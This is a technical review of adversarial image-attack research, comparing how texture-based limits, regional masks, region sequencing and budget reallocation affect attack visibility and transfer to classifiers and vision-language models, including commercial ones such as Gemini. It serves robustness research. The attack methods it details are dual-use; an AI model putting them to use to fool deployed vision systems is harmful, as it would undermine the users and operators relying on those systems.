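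In the other test, ten people each saw 40 images and had to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed. They were told that half were perturbed, but all 40 were, ten from each of four attacks with the same 16/255 limit. They picked 84 percent of the images from AnyAttack, 54 percent from SSA-CWA, and about 30 percent each from M-Attack and M-Attack-V2. Because everyone had to pick half the images, these figures must average 50 percent, so they rank the attacks but aren't detection rates. They still show that attacks with the same peak limit can differ greatly in visibility.

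### VIP: no limit against a loose limit

*VIP* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) is designed to hide an object in a photograph from a vision-language model while leaving the model able to describe the rest. The model's image encoder is a vision transformer, and each of its layers computes how much attention every patch of the image gives to the others. The attack uses gradient steps to reduce both the attention given to patches in the chosen region and the information those patches pass on. The perturbation may fall anywhere in the image.

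The study used 1,000 ImageNet images in which the models had found the object before the attack. After the attack, each model was asked whether the object was there. The main version of the attack had no perturbation limit, and it was compared with two versions that had peak limits on two of the three models. The study doesn't give a separate image count for this comparison.

| | 20/255 | 0.2 (51/255) | No limit |
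|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP2-T5: object still found | 30.8% | 12.2% | 6.1% |
| BLIP2-T5: SSIM / LPIPS | 0.938 / 0.039 | 0.804 / 0.175 | 0.893 / 0.097 |
| Instruct-BLIP: object still found | 39.6% | 7.9% | 10.5% |
| Instruct-BLIP: SSIM / LPIPS | 0.937 / 0.039 | 0.638 / 0.387 | 0.864 / 0.127 |

On both metrics, the images made without a limit were closer to the originals than those made with a limit of 0.2. This is surprising because removing the limit allows larger changes. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues attribute the result to texture. In their example images, the perturbation was most visible in flat areas, and they suggest that a suitable limit depends on the region. With the limit of 0.2, the average SSIM on Instruct-BLIP was below 0.7, the level at which they count an attack as failed.

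However, they didn't try a limit that varies by region, and leave that to future work. The search could also explain the result. It stops once the model no longer finds the object, so if a limit blocks the most effective changes, the search may run longer and spread more noise over the rest of the image. The tightest limit, 20/255, produced the best-looking images by far, but the model still found the object three to five times as often as with no limit. Dropping the 0.2 limit was clearly better only on BLIP2-T5, since on Instruct-BLIP that limit hid the object slightly better. The comparison concerns only image quality, and each model was attacked directly, without testing whether the attacks transfer to other models.

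### IAP: choosing where to put a patch

Texture can also decide where an attack goes. Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, designed an adversarial patch that people would overlook. The attack slides a window over the image and gives each position a score:

G = Σ Jₚ · (σₚ + c), summed over the pixels p in the window.

J is an importance map from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to estimate which parts of an image support the model's answer. The term σ is Croce and Hein's measure of local variation, averaged over the colour channels, and c is a tiny constant. Suppose J is 0.9 and σ is 0.05 throughout a smooth window on the main object, while J is 0.5 and σ is 0.35 throughout a textured window beside it. The smooth window scores 0.045 per pixel and the textured one 0.175, so the attack chooses the textured window even though J is higher in the smooth one.

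The patch starts as a copy of the pixels already there, with no limit on how much their values may change. At each step, the loss penalises changes more heavily in smooth areas, and the update is larger where σ is larger. All three colour channels use the same averaged gradient, which is meant to preserve the base colour.

Dutta and Zhang tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet images, using patches that covered 14 percent of the picture to try to make four classifiers label it "toaster". They compared it with PGD confined to a patch, with pixel changes capped at 16/255. The scores below are for the patch area only.

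| Target | ASR: IAP / PGD patch | LPIPS: IAP / PGD patch | SSIM: IAP / PGD patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99.5% / 97.8% | 0.12 / 0.24 | 0.94 / 0.79 |
| VGG16 | 99.1% / 96.5% | 0.23 / 0.32 | 0.90 / 0.81 |
| Swin-T | 99.6% / 98.8% | 0.06 / 0.19 | 0.98 / 0.80 |
| Swin-B | 99.4% / 70.5% | 0.07 / 0.20 | 0.97 / 0.80 |

The success rates are close on the first three classifiers, so the comparison is a reasonable test of how well the attacks hide their perturbations. Human viewers agreed with the metrics. Dutta and Zhang showed 28 people 20 pairs of a clean and a perturbed image, half of them made with IAP. For each pair, viewers could answer that one image was perturbed, that both looked clean or that both looked perturbed. They picked out the perturbed image in 4.2 percent of the IAP pairs and 94.5 percent of the PGD pairs. All 28 had a background in machine learning, and 82 percent knew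 about adversarial examples, so they were probably harder to fool than most people.

It is less clear how much of this comes from the choice of location. When Dutta and Zhang replaced their update rule with Adam, a standard optimiser, the patches became much more visible. They credit the rule with most of the invisibility. The rule also uses texture, but unlike a PGD patch it preserves colour too, so the 94.5 percent can't be attributed to the lack of a texture map alone.

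The evidence on transfer is weaker. Dutta and Zhang made patches on the same four classifiers and tried them on six others, counting any wrong answer as a success. They call the transfer rates reasonable and say the rates depend on the two architectures' similarity and relative size. But they plot rates only for IAP, with no comparison to patches placed or shaped in some other way, so the test can't show whether texture helped. A separate black-box experiment reached 89 to 97 percent on five classifiers, but it used up to 12,000 queries per image to refine the patch on the target, so those rates reflect much more than transfer.

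### Whether texture-based limits improve transfer

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Perception Improvement for Free*, addressed both claims with transfer attacks. They borrowed a model of just-noticeable differences from image compression, which estimates how far each pixel can change before people notice:

limit = T + B − 0.3 · min(T, B).

T measures texture and B adjusts for brightness. On the 0–255 scale, B is largest in black areas, smallest around mid-grey, and rises to 6 in white areas. For a smooth sky at brightness 191, T is 0 and B is 4.5, so the limit is 4.5. If a textured area of the same brightness had a T of 20, its limit would be about 23. Unlike Croce and Hein's formula, this one allows some change in a perfectly flat sky.

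The attack multiplies the sign of each gradient by the pixel's limit, so it can use any existing method of computing the gradient. Wang, Feng and colleagues also built a version that sets limits on wave patterns of different frequencies instead of on single pixels. They report considerably better image quality at a comparable attack success rate, and a higher success rate at comparable quality. For the wave-pattern version, that increase in success rate averaged more than 10 percent.

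That supports both claims, with some reservations. The attack may scale the limits up, because exceeding them often does little visible harm, so they don't guarantee invisibility. The published procedure also checks the black-box model after every step and stops once the model makes a mistake. An attacker who relies on transfer alone can't do that. If the uniform attacks ran all their steps, part of the quality gain would come from stopping early.

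The higher ASR at comparable quality also doesn't mean that texture makes a perturbation transfer better at the same peak. Compared with a uniform attack at that peak, the texture-based attack gives up some possible perturbations to look better. *AdvJND* (2020) and similar attacks make the same trade. *AdvJND* puts more noise into complex textures and judges the result by how well the pattern of edges survives. Not every attack redistributes its budget to make the changes harder to see. *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026) moves change to pixels that matter to the model without optimising perceptual similarity.

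A texture-based limit should also have to beat a uniform attack with a smaller budget. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of comparison in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, varying the peak limit from 2/255 to 32/255. At a fixed limit of 16/255, stronger transfer attacks produced worse-looking images than plain PGD. At the same ASR, their images looked better on almost all metrics because they needed a smaller budget. Lowering ε can therefore turn better transfer into a less visible perturbation.

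Dai and colleagues then improved image quality without a texture map. Ordinary attacks push many pixels up to the cap, which causes coloured speckles. Their method, ST, keeps a running record of the changes already made and subtracts a multiple of it from each new step, which pulls pixels back from the cap. Across the attacks they modified, LPIPS improved by 17 percent on average at 16/255, and the ASR held steady or rose. At matched high success rates, the best versions had better quality scores than three transfer attacks designed for stealth. The ASR in the main comparison is an average over seven unseen models and the surrogate itself, so it doesn't measure transfer alone.

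## Attacking one region or the whole image

A texture-based limit lets some pixels change more than others. An attacker can also leave part of the image untouched. Published results conflict on whether this helps an attack transfer to other models. In one study, most perturbations still fooled other models when they covered less than half of the image. In another, transfer improved when the attack made the perturbation in each part of the image effective on its own.

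### Keeping the attack inside a mask

Ozbulak, Peck and colleagues (2020), in *Regional Image Perturbation Reduces Lp Norms of Adversarial Examples*, took an ordinary gradient-sign attack and multiplied each step by a mask:

next image = current image + α · sign(gradient) ⊙ mask,

where the mask is 1 inside the chosen region and 0 elsewhere. Each of the 250 steps changed a pixel value by about 1/255, with no peak limit on the total. They compared a square in the centre of the image, a frame around its edge and randomly scattered pixels, each covering about 17, 28 or 45 percent of the image. AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, all convolutional networks, took turns as surrogate and target.

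For each pair of models, they collected 2,000 whole-image perturbations that already fooled the target, then attacked the same images with the masks. They report that, on average, 76 percent of the masked attacks still fooled the target. This is much higher than an ordinary attack success rate because it counts only images where the whole-image attack had succeeded. If that attack had transferred on 40 percent of all images, the 76 percent would amount to about 30 percent of all images.

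The 76 percent figure looks high even as a share of successes. The published results for each pair and mask size range from 52 to 83 percent and average 69 percent. The average is 61 percent for the smallest masks and 78 percent for the largest.

The effect on perturbation size depended on the norm, the region and the models. The table gives the mean Euclidean length and mean peak change for the 17 percent masks, on a scale where 1 is the full brightness range.

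| Region attacked | AlexNet to VGG-16: ℓ2 / peak | ResNet-50 to AlexNet: ℓ2 / peak |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 7.35 / 0.07 | 6.79 / 0.07 |
| Centre square | 6.55 / 0.15 | 3.54 / 0.09 |
| Random pixels | 8.11 / 0.15 | 4.59 / 0.10 |
| Frame | 9.86 / 0.18 | 4.77 / 0.13 |

The centre square shortened the perturbation in both cases, but random pixels and the frame lengthened it when AlexNet was the surrogate. The mean peak rose every time, in one case from about 18/255 to 46/255, although the masked perturbation had a lower peak in 43 percent of individual cases. The masked averages cover only the images that still transferred, which were probably the easier ones, so they may understate the change a regional attack needs.

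When an attack has a limit on how much it can change each pixel, it can't make up for a smaller area by making larger changes there. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise*, ran PGD on Inception-v3 with a limit of 0.02, using 50 images and masks that kept only a central region. PGD succeeded on every image when it could change at least three quarters of the pixels, on 84 percent when it could change half, and on 36 percent when it could change a quarter. Successful attacks on a quarter of the image took about 24 times as many iterations as attacks on the whole. For an attack that penalises the squared size of the change and has no per-pixel limit, the success rate fell only from 82 to 72 percent as the region shrank.

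The limit may not have held exactly in the PGD runs. The range of the noise, from its lowest to its highest value, reportedly grew by 289 percent at the smallest mask. It should have no more than doubled, because one step of 0.01 already produces a range of 0.02 and the limit allows at most 0.04. A looser limit would have helped the attacks on small regions, which makes their poor results more convincing. Reddy and Gujral tested only the model they attacked, so their results don't cover transfer to other models.

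An attack can be effective on a region chosen without regard to the image's content. *XSPA* (2026) confines its changes to a fixed, sparse X shape. In tests on six vision-language models, it led to less consistent captions than any other attack compared.

### Attacking regions in sequence

Kwak, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, keep the same peak limit of 16/255 for every pixel and vary the order in which the attack works on different regions. Their attack, SAGA, is targeted: the aim is to make a model's description of the image match a caption the attacker has chosen. It works as follows:

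1. An open vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, describes the original image. Each word it writes gives different amounts of attention to different image patches. Averaging over the words produces an attention map, which stays fixed from then on.
2. The attack has ten stages. Stage 1 considers the tenth of patches with the most attention, stage 2 the top two tenths, and so on up to the whole image. Each stage selects the three regions with the highest average attention, subject to a limit on overlap.
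3. Each of the 30 regions gets ten of the 300 iterations. An iteration changes a random crop within the region so that it better matches the target caption, according to three CLIP models, which are trained to match images with text. The result is clipped back to 16/255.

SAGA therefore starts in a small area and ends with the whole image available to it. Kwak and colleagues justify the order by what happens to attention when an attack suppresses one region. Attention weights always add up to 1, so whatever the attacked region loses must go elsewhere. If the raw scores outside that region stay the same, the average attention a of any other region rises by

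a · Δ / (1 − m),

where m is the attacked region's share of attention before the attack and Δ the share it loses. In their measurements, the most-attended tenth of patches held about 39 percent of the attention and lost about half of it. The formula then predicts a rise of 32 percent everywhere else. The next tenth rose by 43 percent and the rest of the image by 27 percent. On average, then, the next region in line stayed ahead of the rest, which makes it reasonable to plan the sequence from a single map.

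Kwak and colleagues tested 1,000 images on ten vision-language models, five of them commercial. An attack counted as successful if another language model scored the similarity between the tested model's description and the target caption above 0.5. SAGA's mean success rate was 52 percent, against 44 percent for FOA-Attack and 42 percent for M-Attack, which both update random crops taken from anywhere in the image. All three attacks used the same three CLIP models as surrogates. The largest gain was on Gemini-2.5-Flash, where SAGA reached 52 percent and M-Attack 36 percent. On the open model LLaVA-1.5-7B, SAGA led FOA-Attack by only two percentage points. SAGA also changed the images less, by a mean of 6.9/255 per pixel value against 8.1/255 for M-Attack.

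The ablations suggest that the sequence contributed more than the attention map. Kwak and colleagues ran the same schedule with random regions and with the regions that received the least attention:

| Regions attacked | ASR on Gemini-2.5-Flash | ASR on Qwen3-VL-235B |
|---|---|---|
| Random crops of the whole image (M-Attack) | 36% | 57% |
| Sequence of low-attention regions | 46.2% | 60.5% |
| Sequence of random regions | 47.2% | 62.9% |
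| Sequence of high-attention regions (SAGA) | 51.8% | 64.8% |

Attacking random regions one after another gives about three quarters of SAGA's gain over M-Attack on both Gemini and Qwen. Choosing the regions by attention adds 4.6 points on Gemini and 1.9 on Qwen, though the Qwen difference could be due to chance. This comparison assumes that M-Attack and SAGA differ only in how they choose regions. They use the same surrogate models, but they could differ in other ways.

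When the attack used all its iterations on the first high-attention region, mean ASR on four models fell from 49 to 35 percent. M-Attack, which chooses regions at random, averaged 39 percent on the same models. Kwak and colleagues attribute the drop to the attack continuing to work on the region after its influence has faded.

The number of stages and regions also mattered. Using five stages instead of ten gave 43 percent, and using one region per stage instead of three gave 42 percent. Kwak and colleagues compared these settings on the same four models, which also appear in the main results. An attacker who couldn't test on the target might choose worse settings and lose much of the advantage.

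### A target object in every block

*Everywhere Attack* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem with targeted attacks on image classifiers. If the attacker wants a photograph classified as "marmoset", the perturbation may create marmoset-like features in the lower part of the image because the surrogate model responds to them there. Another classifier may base its "marmoset" score on a different part of the image and not respond to them.

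The attacker doesn't know which part of the image the target model will use, so the everywhere attack puts marmoset features in every part. It divides the image into a 4 by 4 grid of blocks and picks nine at random in every iteration. For each of these blocks, it makes a copy of the image and fills everything outside the block with the average colour of the dataset. It computes one gradient from the nine copies and the complete image, all with the same target class. A block can lower the loss on its own copy only if it looks like a marmoset to the surrogate without the rest of the picture.

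The effect is easiest to see when the attack starts from a plain grey image and must produce a pattern that works on many photographs. With "chickadee" as the target class, the ordinary attack produced one large bird, while the everywhere version produced at least four small ones.

The main tests used 1,000 images, a peak limit of 16/255 and 200 iterations. Zeng and colleagues added the method to six existing targeted attacks. One of them, the Logit attack, directly raises the surrogate's raw score for the target class. Its success rates, without and with the everywhere method, were:

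| Surrogate | Mean over four targets | Swin, a transformer |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 38.6% → 49.7% | 13.4% → 28.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 24.2% → 38.5% | 10.5% → 23.8% |
| VGG-16 | 7.7% → 15.2% | 6.5% → 13.1% |
| Inception-v3 | 2.1% → 8.4% | 0.2% → 3.4% |

The strongest of the six attacks improved too, from 60.9 to 69.8 percent with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. On Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service, the target label appeared for 47 of 100 images, up from 26. The supplement to *Everywhere Attack* tests three more transformers, on which the Logit attack from ResNet-50 rose from 8.2 to 18.3 percent on average.

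These gains required extra computation. Both attacks ran for 200 iterations, but the everywhere attack processes ten images in each iteration and the ordinary attack processes one. Zeng and colleagues didn't test the ordinary attack with ten randomly altered copies of the whole image per iteration, so the results don't show how much of the gain comes from local targets and how much from averaging more gradients. In the supplement's tests, success rose steadily as the attack sampled more blocks and levelled off at about ten.

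To check their explanation, Zeng and colleagues used Grad-CAM to map the areas that supported the target class in each model, then measured how much of the target model's area fell within the surrogate's. With VGG-16 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the target, this coverage rose from 38 to 65 percent. But a larger surrogate area raises coverage wherever it lies, and the everywhere attack is designed to enlarge that area. The increase therefore shows that the attack spreads its features, but it is weaker evidence that the spreading causes the better transfer.

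They also suggest that ordinary attacks may transfer less well because they depend on distant parts of the perturbation working together, an interaction that earlier research linked to poor transfer. Blocks that work separately don't need it. Mi, Zhong and Li (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Local Perturbation Augmentation*, report a similar result, although "local" in their title refers to randomly chosen pixel values rather than regions. Transfer improves when they randomly switch off 95 percent of the perturbation and amplify the rest while computing gradients. The finished perturbation still covers the whole image.

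### When to concentrate and when to spread

None of the three groups tested the others' attacks on its own models, so we can only infer how their results fit together. Most of the apparent conflict probably comes from the limits they used. Ozbulak and colleagues set no peak limit, so their attacks could make larger changes in a small region. SAGA and the everywhere attack both have a peak limit of 16/255, so leaving half the image alone gives up half of the possible change without allowing larger changes elsewhere. Reddy and Gujral's results and those of the single-region version of SAGA are consistent with this explanation.

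SAGA and the everywhere attack are more alike than their descriptions suggest. SAGA works on one region at a time but eventually uses the whole image, while the everywhere attack works on many regions at once. Both make small parts of the image match the target separately, because SAGA also compares crops, not the full image, with the caption.

Both attacks are targeted, so the difference between targeted and untargeted attacks can't explain why one perturbs the image region by region and the other perturbs all of it. It may explain why the whole-image attack needs to spread its perturbation. An untargeted attack only has to damage evidence for the correct class, which already has a location in the original image, whereas a target such as the marmoset has no location until the attack creates one. Zeng and colleagues, citing earlier work, say that the areas used to recognize the correct class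 tend to overlap between classifiers, while those for a target class vary greatly.

Not all models rely on the same regions. Awad and colleagues found that ordinary classifiers, unlike adversarially trained ones, each rely on their own narrow cues, and *SegTrans* (2025) shows that segmentation models, which label every pixel, respond to different parts of the same perturbed image. Concentrating the perturbation on regions that the surrogate and target share should reduce transfer only slightly, but when they rely on different regions, a perturbation spread across the image is more likely to reach the ones that matter to the target.

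The type of model may also matter. A vision-language model can draw on many parts of a picture to describe it, so an attack that changes only the most prominent object may leave enough of the scene to describe. This would fit the poor result of the single-region version of SAGA, but confirming it would require a comparison with classifiers using the same surrogates and schedule.

When the only limit is on how much each pixel can change, the evidence favours eventually perturbing the whole image. The choice of region matters more when the total perturbation is limited, as in *Don't Waste the Noise*.

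## Moving a fixed budget to sensitive pixels: a controlled test

When the total change to an image is fixed, an attacker can change one pixel more only by changing others less. In *Don't Waste the Noise*, Shirian and Vadaei tested how much the choice of pixels matters. Their guided attack uses an importance map only to steer the search, so it can choose from the same perturbations as the attacks they compare it with.

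### The limits and the importance map

A perturbation has to meet three conditions:

- Its total budget is a mean change of at most 4/255 per pixel value: ‖δ‖₁ / D ≤ 4/255, where D is the number of pixel values.
- No pixel value changes by more than its own cap. The caps average 12/255 and range from about 6/255 to 18/255. The three colour values at a location share one cap.
- Every pixel value stays between black and white.

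Shirian and Vadaei drew the caps at random, without looking at the image or the classifier, and gave every attack the same caps for the same image. With these limits, an attacker could change every value by 4/255, as a uniform attack with that peak would, or push about a third of the values to their caps and leave the rest unchanged.

The attack builds its importance map in four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the classifier's raw score for the correct class with respect to each pixel value of the unaltered image.
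2. At each location, average the sizes of the three colour gradients.
3. Cut the highest half percent of these averages down to a common ceiling, so that a few extreme pixels don't dominate.
4. Rescale the map so that it averages 1, and keep every value between 0.05 and 8.

A location with M = 2 is thus about twice as sensitive as the average. The attack computes the map once, before its first step, and then maximises

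classification loss + λ · R, with R = (1 / (D · b)) · Σ (Mᵢ − 1) · |δᵢ|,

where b is the mean budget of 4/255 and λ, the allocation weight, sets how strongly the map steers the search. (The published formula smooths |δᵢ| slightly near zero.) The attack takes 50 gradient-sign steps with momentum. After each one it clips the changes to their caps and, if the total is too large, takes an equal amount off every change until the total fits.

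### Why the reward uses M − 1

Subtracting 1 centres the map at zero, so changing an above-average pixel is rewarded and changing a below-average pixel is penalised. The example below has four pixels, a total budget of 16 (a mean of 4 per pixel), caps of 12 and a step of 2. The importance values are invented, and the reward alone sets the direction of the step.

| | Pixel A | Pixel B | Pixel C | Pixel D | Total |
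|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance M | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |
| Change at the start | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Push from a reward based on M | +2.5 | +0.8 | +0.4 | +0.3 | |
| Change after one step | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Change after shrinking to the budget | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Push from a reward based on M − 1 | +1.5 | −0.2 | −0.6 | −0.7 | |
| Change after one step | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 12 |

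Without centring, the reward pushes every change outward. The sign operation makes the four pushes equal, and the shrinking step then undoes them, so A gains nothing over D. With centring, A grows while the others shrink, which frees 4 units of the budget. These units can go to any pixel where the gradient of the classification loss outweighs the reward. Pixel B could easily regain some of them, since its push is only −0.2.

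### Ten robust classifiers

The tests covered ten classifiers built to resist attacks. Shirian and Vadaei attacked only images that each classifier had labelled correctly, so the attack success rate (ASR) doesn't include mistakes the classifier would have made without the attack. Each CIFAR classifier had between 6,734 and 9,368 such images, and each ImageNet classifier had 1,000.

They compared the guided attack with three others that they had adapted to the same limits. Two were versions of Auto-PGD with different losses. The third was the Probability Margin Attack (PMA) from *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024), which raises the probability of the most probable wrong class relative to that of the correct class. Each attack ran for 50 steps from one start.

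| Classifier | Type | Best of the three rivals | Guided attack | Gain in points | Guided: share of change in the top 10% of locations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-94-16 | convolutional | 10.28% | 17.98% | 7.70 | 30.4% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | convolutional | 12.80% | 20.25% | 7.45 | 29.1% |
| CIFAR-10, XCiT-S12 | transformer | 17.03% | 22.52% | 5.49 | 25.2% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | convolutional | 28.44% | 35.41% | 6.97 | 25.0% |
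| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | convolutional | 25.38% | 32.53% | 7.15 | 26.2% |
| CIFAR-100, XCiT-S12 | transformer | 30.83% | 33.35% | 2.52 | 22.8% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L | convolutional | 27.00% | 42.90% | 15.90 | 21.6% |
| ImageNet, Peng and colleagues' network | convolutional | 37.20% | 54.90% | 17.70 | 20.8% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B with convolutional stem | transformer | 34.10% | 44.00% | 9.90 | 19.4% |
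| ImageNet, Swin-L | transformer | 28.20% | 36.00% | 7.80 | 19.2% |

The guided attack did better on all ten classifiers, by 2.52 to 17.70 points. Even the smallest gain is unlikely to be due to chance, since its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 2.0 to 3.1 points. In each dataset, the gains were smaller on the transformers than on the convolutional networks. Shirian and Vadaei don't discuss this pattern, and it rests on only four transformers.

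The last column shows how much of the change went into the most important tenth of locations. The rivals put 10.6 to 11.3 percent there, close to an even spread. The guided attack put 19 to 30 percent there without using more of the total budget. Because the caps average three times the mean budget, a tenth of the locations can hold only about 30 percent of the total. On the two convolutional CIFAR-10 networks, the guided attack almost filled the top tenth to its caps.

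RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, lists the first classifier in the table at 93.68 percent accuracy on clean images and 73.71 percent under a standard set of attacks with a peak limit of 8/255. Those attacks fool it on about 21 percent of the images it would otherwise get right. The guided attack reaches 18 percent with at most half the total change, though it may change single values by more than twice as much.

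### What the shuffled map shows

A gain over three competing methods could come from the map or from another part of the optimiser, so Shirian and Vadaei changed only the map. They tested 1,000 images from each CIFAR dataset on WRN-28-10 and 500 ImageNet images on Swin-L.

| Version of the attack | ASR, CIFAR-10 | ASR, CIFAR-100 | ASR, ImageNet | Share in the top 10%, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
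| No map (λ = 0) | 10.2% | 23.9% | 24.0% | 10.7% |
| Map without centring | 3.9% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 10.3% |
| Shuffled map, mean of five shuffles | 14.2% | 28.2% | 29.2% | 13.7% |
| Inverted map | 14.5% | 25.9% | 23.4% | 8.2% |
| Blurred map | 17.6% | 34.4% | 36.2% | 24.7% |
| Full method | 19.6% | 37.9% | 36.8% | 29.1% |

The shuffled map has the same values as the real one but in random places, so it contains no information about which pixels matter. It still produced 43 percent of the real map's gain over using no map on CIFAR-10, 31 percent on CIFAR-100 and 41 percent on ImageNet. The results barely varied between shuffles. A good part of the benefit therefore comes from making the perturbation uneven, whichever pixels receive more.

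This result is puzzling because, if the loss rose in proportion to each change, moving change between random pixels would leave the expected result the same. The optimiser probably explains it. An attack that steps every pixel by the same amount tends to spread its budget evenly. The centred reward makes the spread less even by shrinking some changes, which frees budget for the classification loss to use. The last column fits this explanation, since the share of change in the truly important locations rose from 10.7 to 13.7 percent with the shuffled map, although the map didn't point there.

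Inverting the map, so that it favours the least important pixels, still beat using no map on both CIFAR datasets, but did slightly worse than no map on ImageNet. The uncentred version spread the change almost evenly across pixels, as expected from the four-pixel example. It was the weakest version, well below the one with no map, perhaps because a constant outward push makes it harder for the attack to reverse a change that started in the wrong direction.

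Placing the change well accounts for the rest of the gain, but the placement needn't be exact. Blurring the map led to a drop of only 0.6 points on ImageNet and 2 to 3.5 points on the CIFAR datasets. A map that marks the right areas might do nearly as well as one that marks the right pixels, so it could be made from sources other than gradients, such as text that names the objects in a picture.

### Other explanations for the gain

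The guided attack computes one extra gradient to make its map. Shirian and Vadaei removed one of the 50 attack steps to compensate, and the ASR stayed at 19.6, 37.9 and 36.8 percent. The guided attack then computes as many gradients as Auto-PGD, but it runs the classifier forward about twice as often and takes about 40 percent longer. It needs nearly the same amount of computation as PMA.

The gain isn't limited to one loss either. Adding the map to attacks with four different losses raised the ASR on all three datasets, by about 6 to 17 points. Both the smallest and largest gains were on ImageNet.

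Replacing the random caps with a flat 12/255 left the ASR unchanged to the last reported digit, at 19.6 percent on CIFAR-10 and 36.8 percent on ImageNet. Including the test with one step fewer, there are five exact ties. This is surprising because a single image shifts the CIFAR figures by 0.1 points, and a more exact method of enforcing the limits moved the same three rates by 0.2 to 0.4 points. These controls are worth rerunning independently.

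Removing the caps entirely raised the ASR on ImageNet to 40.4 percent but lowered it on CIFAR-10 to 18.3 percent. Looser limits can't hurt an attack that finds the best perturbation available, so the CIFAR-10 drop shows that the guided attack doesn't always find it.

### Too much weight on the map

Steering harder always moved more change to the important locations, but it didn't always fool the classifier more often.

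| Allocation weight λ | CIFAR-10: ASR | CIFAR-10: share in top 10% | ImageNet: ASR | ImageNet: share in top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 10.7% | 24.0% | 10.5% |
| 0.1 | 17.9% | 24.3% | 32.6% | 16.4% |
| 0.2 | 20.3% | 26.6% | 36.8% | 19.0% |
| 0.35 | 20.6% | 28.2% | 40.8% | 21.2% |
| 0.5 | 19.6% | 29.1% | 41.2% | 22.7% |
| 0.75 | 16.9% | 29.8% | 43.0% | 24.5% |
| 1.0 | 14.7% | 30.2% | 41.0% | 25.7% |

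On CIFAR-10, the ASR peaked at λ = 0.35 and had lost more than half of its gain by λ = 1. At λ = 1, the reward probably overrides the classification loss, so the attack fills the top locations whether or not this still helps. The map also describes only the unaltered image, so it may become less accurate as the perturbation grows.

Shirian and Vadaei chose λ on 100 separate images per dataset, which gave 0.5 for both CIFAR datasets and 0.2 for ImageNet. They kept these values even though 0.75 later worked better on ImageNet in the larger test. This was the right choice because it avoided tuning λ on the test results, but it means the ImageNet gains in the main table may be somewhat low.

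The stronger attack is also easier to see, at least by these metrics. On CIFAR-10, the largest change to a single value averaged 16.8/255 for the guided attack and 11 to 12/255 for the other attacks, and SSIM fell from about 0.98 to 0.955. On ImageNet, LPIPS rose from 0.042 to 0.051. Shirian and Vadaei found the same pattern when they compared only images on which both attacks had succeeded.

### ℓ1-APGD, the stronger rival

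The three attacks used for comparison in the main table are derived from attacks that suit a peak limit better than a total budget. The obvious attack to compare against is ℓ1-APGD, which *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) introduced for total budgets.

They started from the best single step under a total budget when pixel values must also stay between black and white. If the loss behaves linearly, the attacker should take the values in order of gradient size, largest first, and change each as much as allowed until the budget runs out. With a cap of 12/255 per value and a mean budget of 4/255, the same reasoning would change the most sensitive third of the values by the full 12/255.

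In practice, a step that sparse makes slow progress, so ℓ1-APGD starts by changing the fifth of all pixel values with the largest gradients, then narrows down. At regular intervals, it counts the values that the best perturbation so far has altered and has the next steps change two thirds as many. To find a good starting point, the full version runs the first 60 percent of its iterations under larger budgets, first three times and then twice the real one. ℓ1-APGD chooses its pixels from the current gradient at every step, while the guided attack keeps the map of the clean image.

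Shirian and Vadaei adapted two attacks to their caps and total budget, ℓ1-APGD and Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN), which searches for the smallest successful change. They report the results in an appendix and state that adapted ℓ1-APGD remains stronger than their method.

| Classifier | Best of the three rivals | Guided attack | Adapted FMN | Adapted ℓ1-APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-94-16 | 10.3% | 18.0% | 22.9% | 32.6% |
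| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 25.4% | 32.5% | 43.2% | 49.2% |
| ImageNet, Swin-L | 28.2% | 36.0% | 16.5% | 69.0% |

Using the map closes roughly a fifth to a third of the gap between the ordinary attacks and ℓ1-APGD. On the CIFAR-10 classifier, the guided attack already put about as much of its change into its top tenth of locations as the caps allow, so insufficient concentration can't explain why it lost. A more likely reason is that the sensitive pixels change during the attack. Shirian and Vadaei mention updating the map during the attack as a possible extension, but they didn't test this or add their reward to ℓ1-APGD.

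Independent tests also rank ℓ1-APGD highly. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) gave over 100 attack implementations the same limit of 2,000 forward and backward passes and scored each by how close it came to the smallest successful perturbations that any of them had found. Among the attacks for total budgets, ℓ1-APGD came second on CIFAR-10, with 90.9 percent against the winner's 93.2, and first on ImageNet, with 98 percent. These tests had no caps on single values, but they show that any new way to distribute a total budget has to be compared with ℓ1-APGD.

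### What follows for transfer

Shirian and Vadaei computed every map and every gradient on the classifier they were attacking. The main text therefore covers only white-box attacks, and the appendices contain no transfer results. A perturbation concentrated on one classifier's sensitive pixels might fool other classifiers more or less often than one spread evenly.

Research on sparse attacks, which alter only a small share of the pixels, gives some reason to expect weaker transfer. *Transferable Sparse Adversarial Attack* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2021) attributes the poor transfer of earlier sparse attacks to overfitting to the model that supplied the gradients. In *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (Song and Jung, 2026), gradient-based attacks that used ResNet-50 as the surrogate and altered 10 to 13 percent of the pixels fooled it at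 least 99.95 percent of the time. The best of them averaged 20.3 percent on five other convolutional networks and 6.9 percent on five transformers. The guided perturbations are much less sparse and have a larger total budget, so they would probably lose less of their success on other models, but they carry the same kind of risk.

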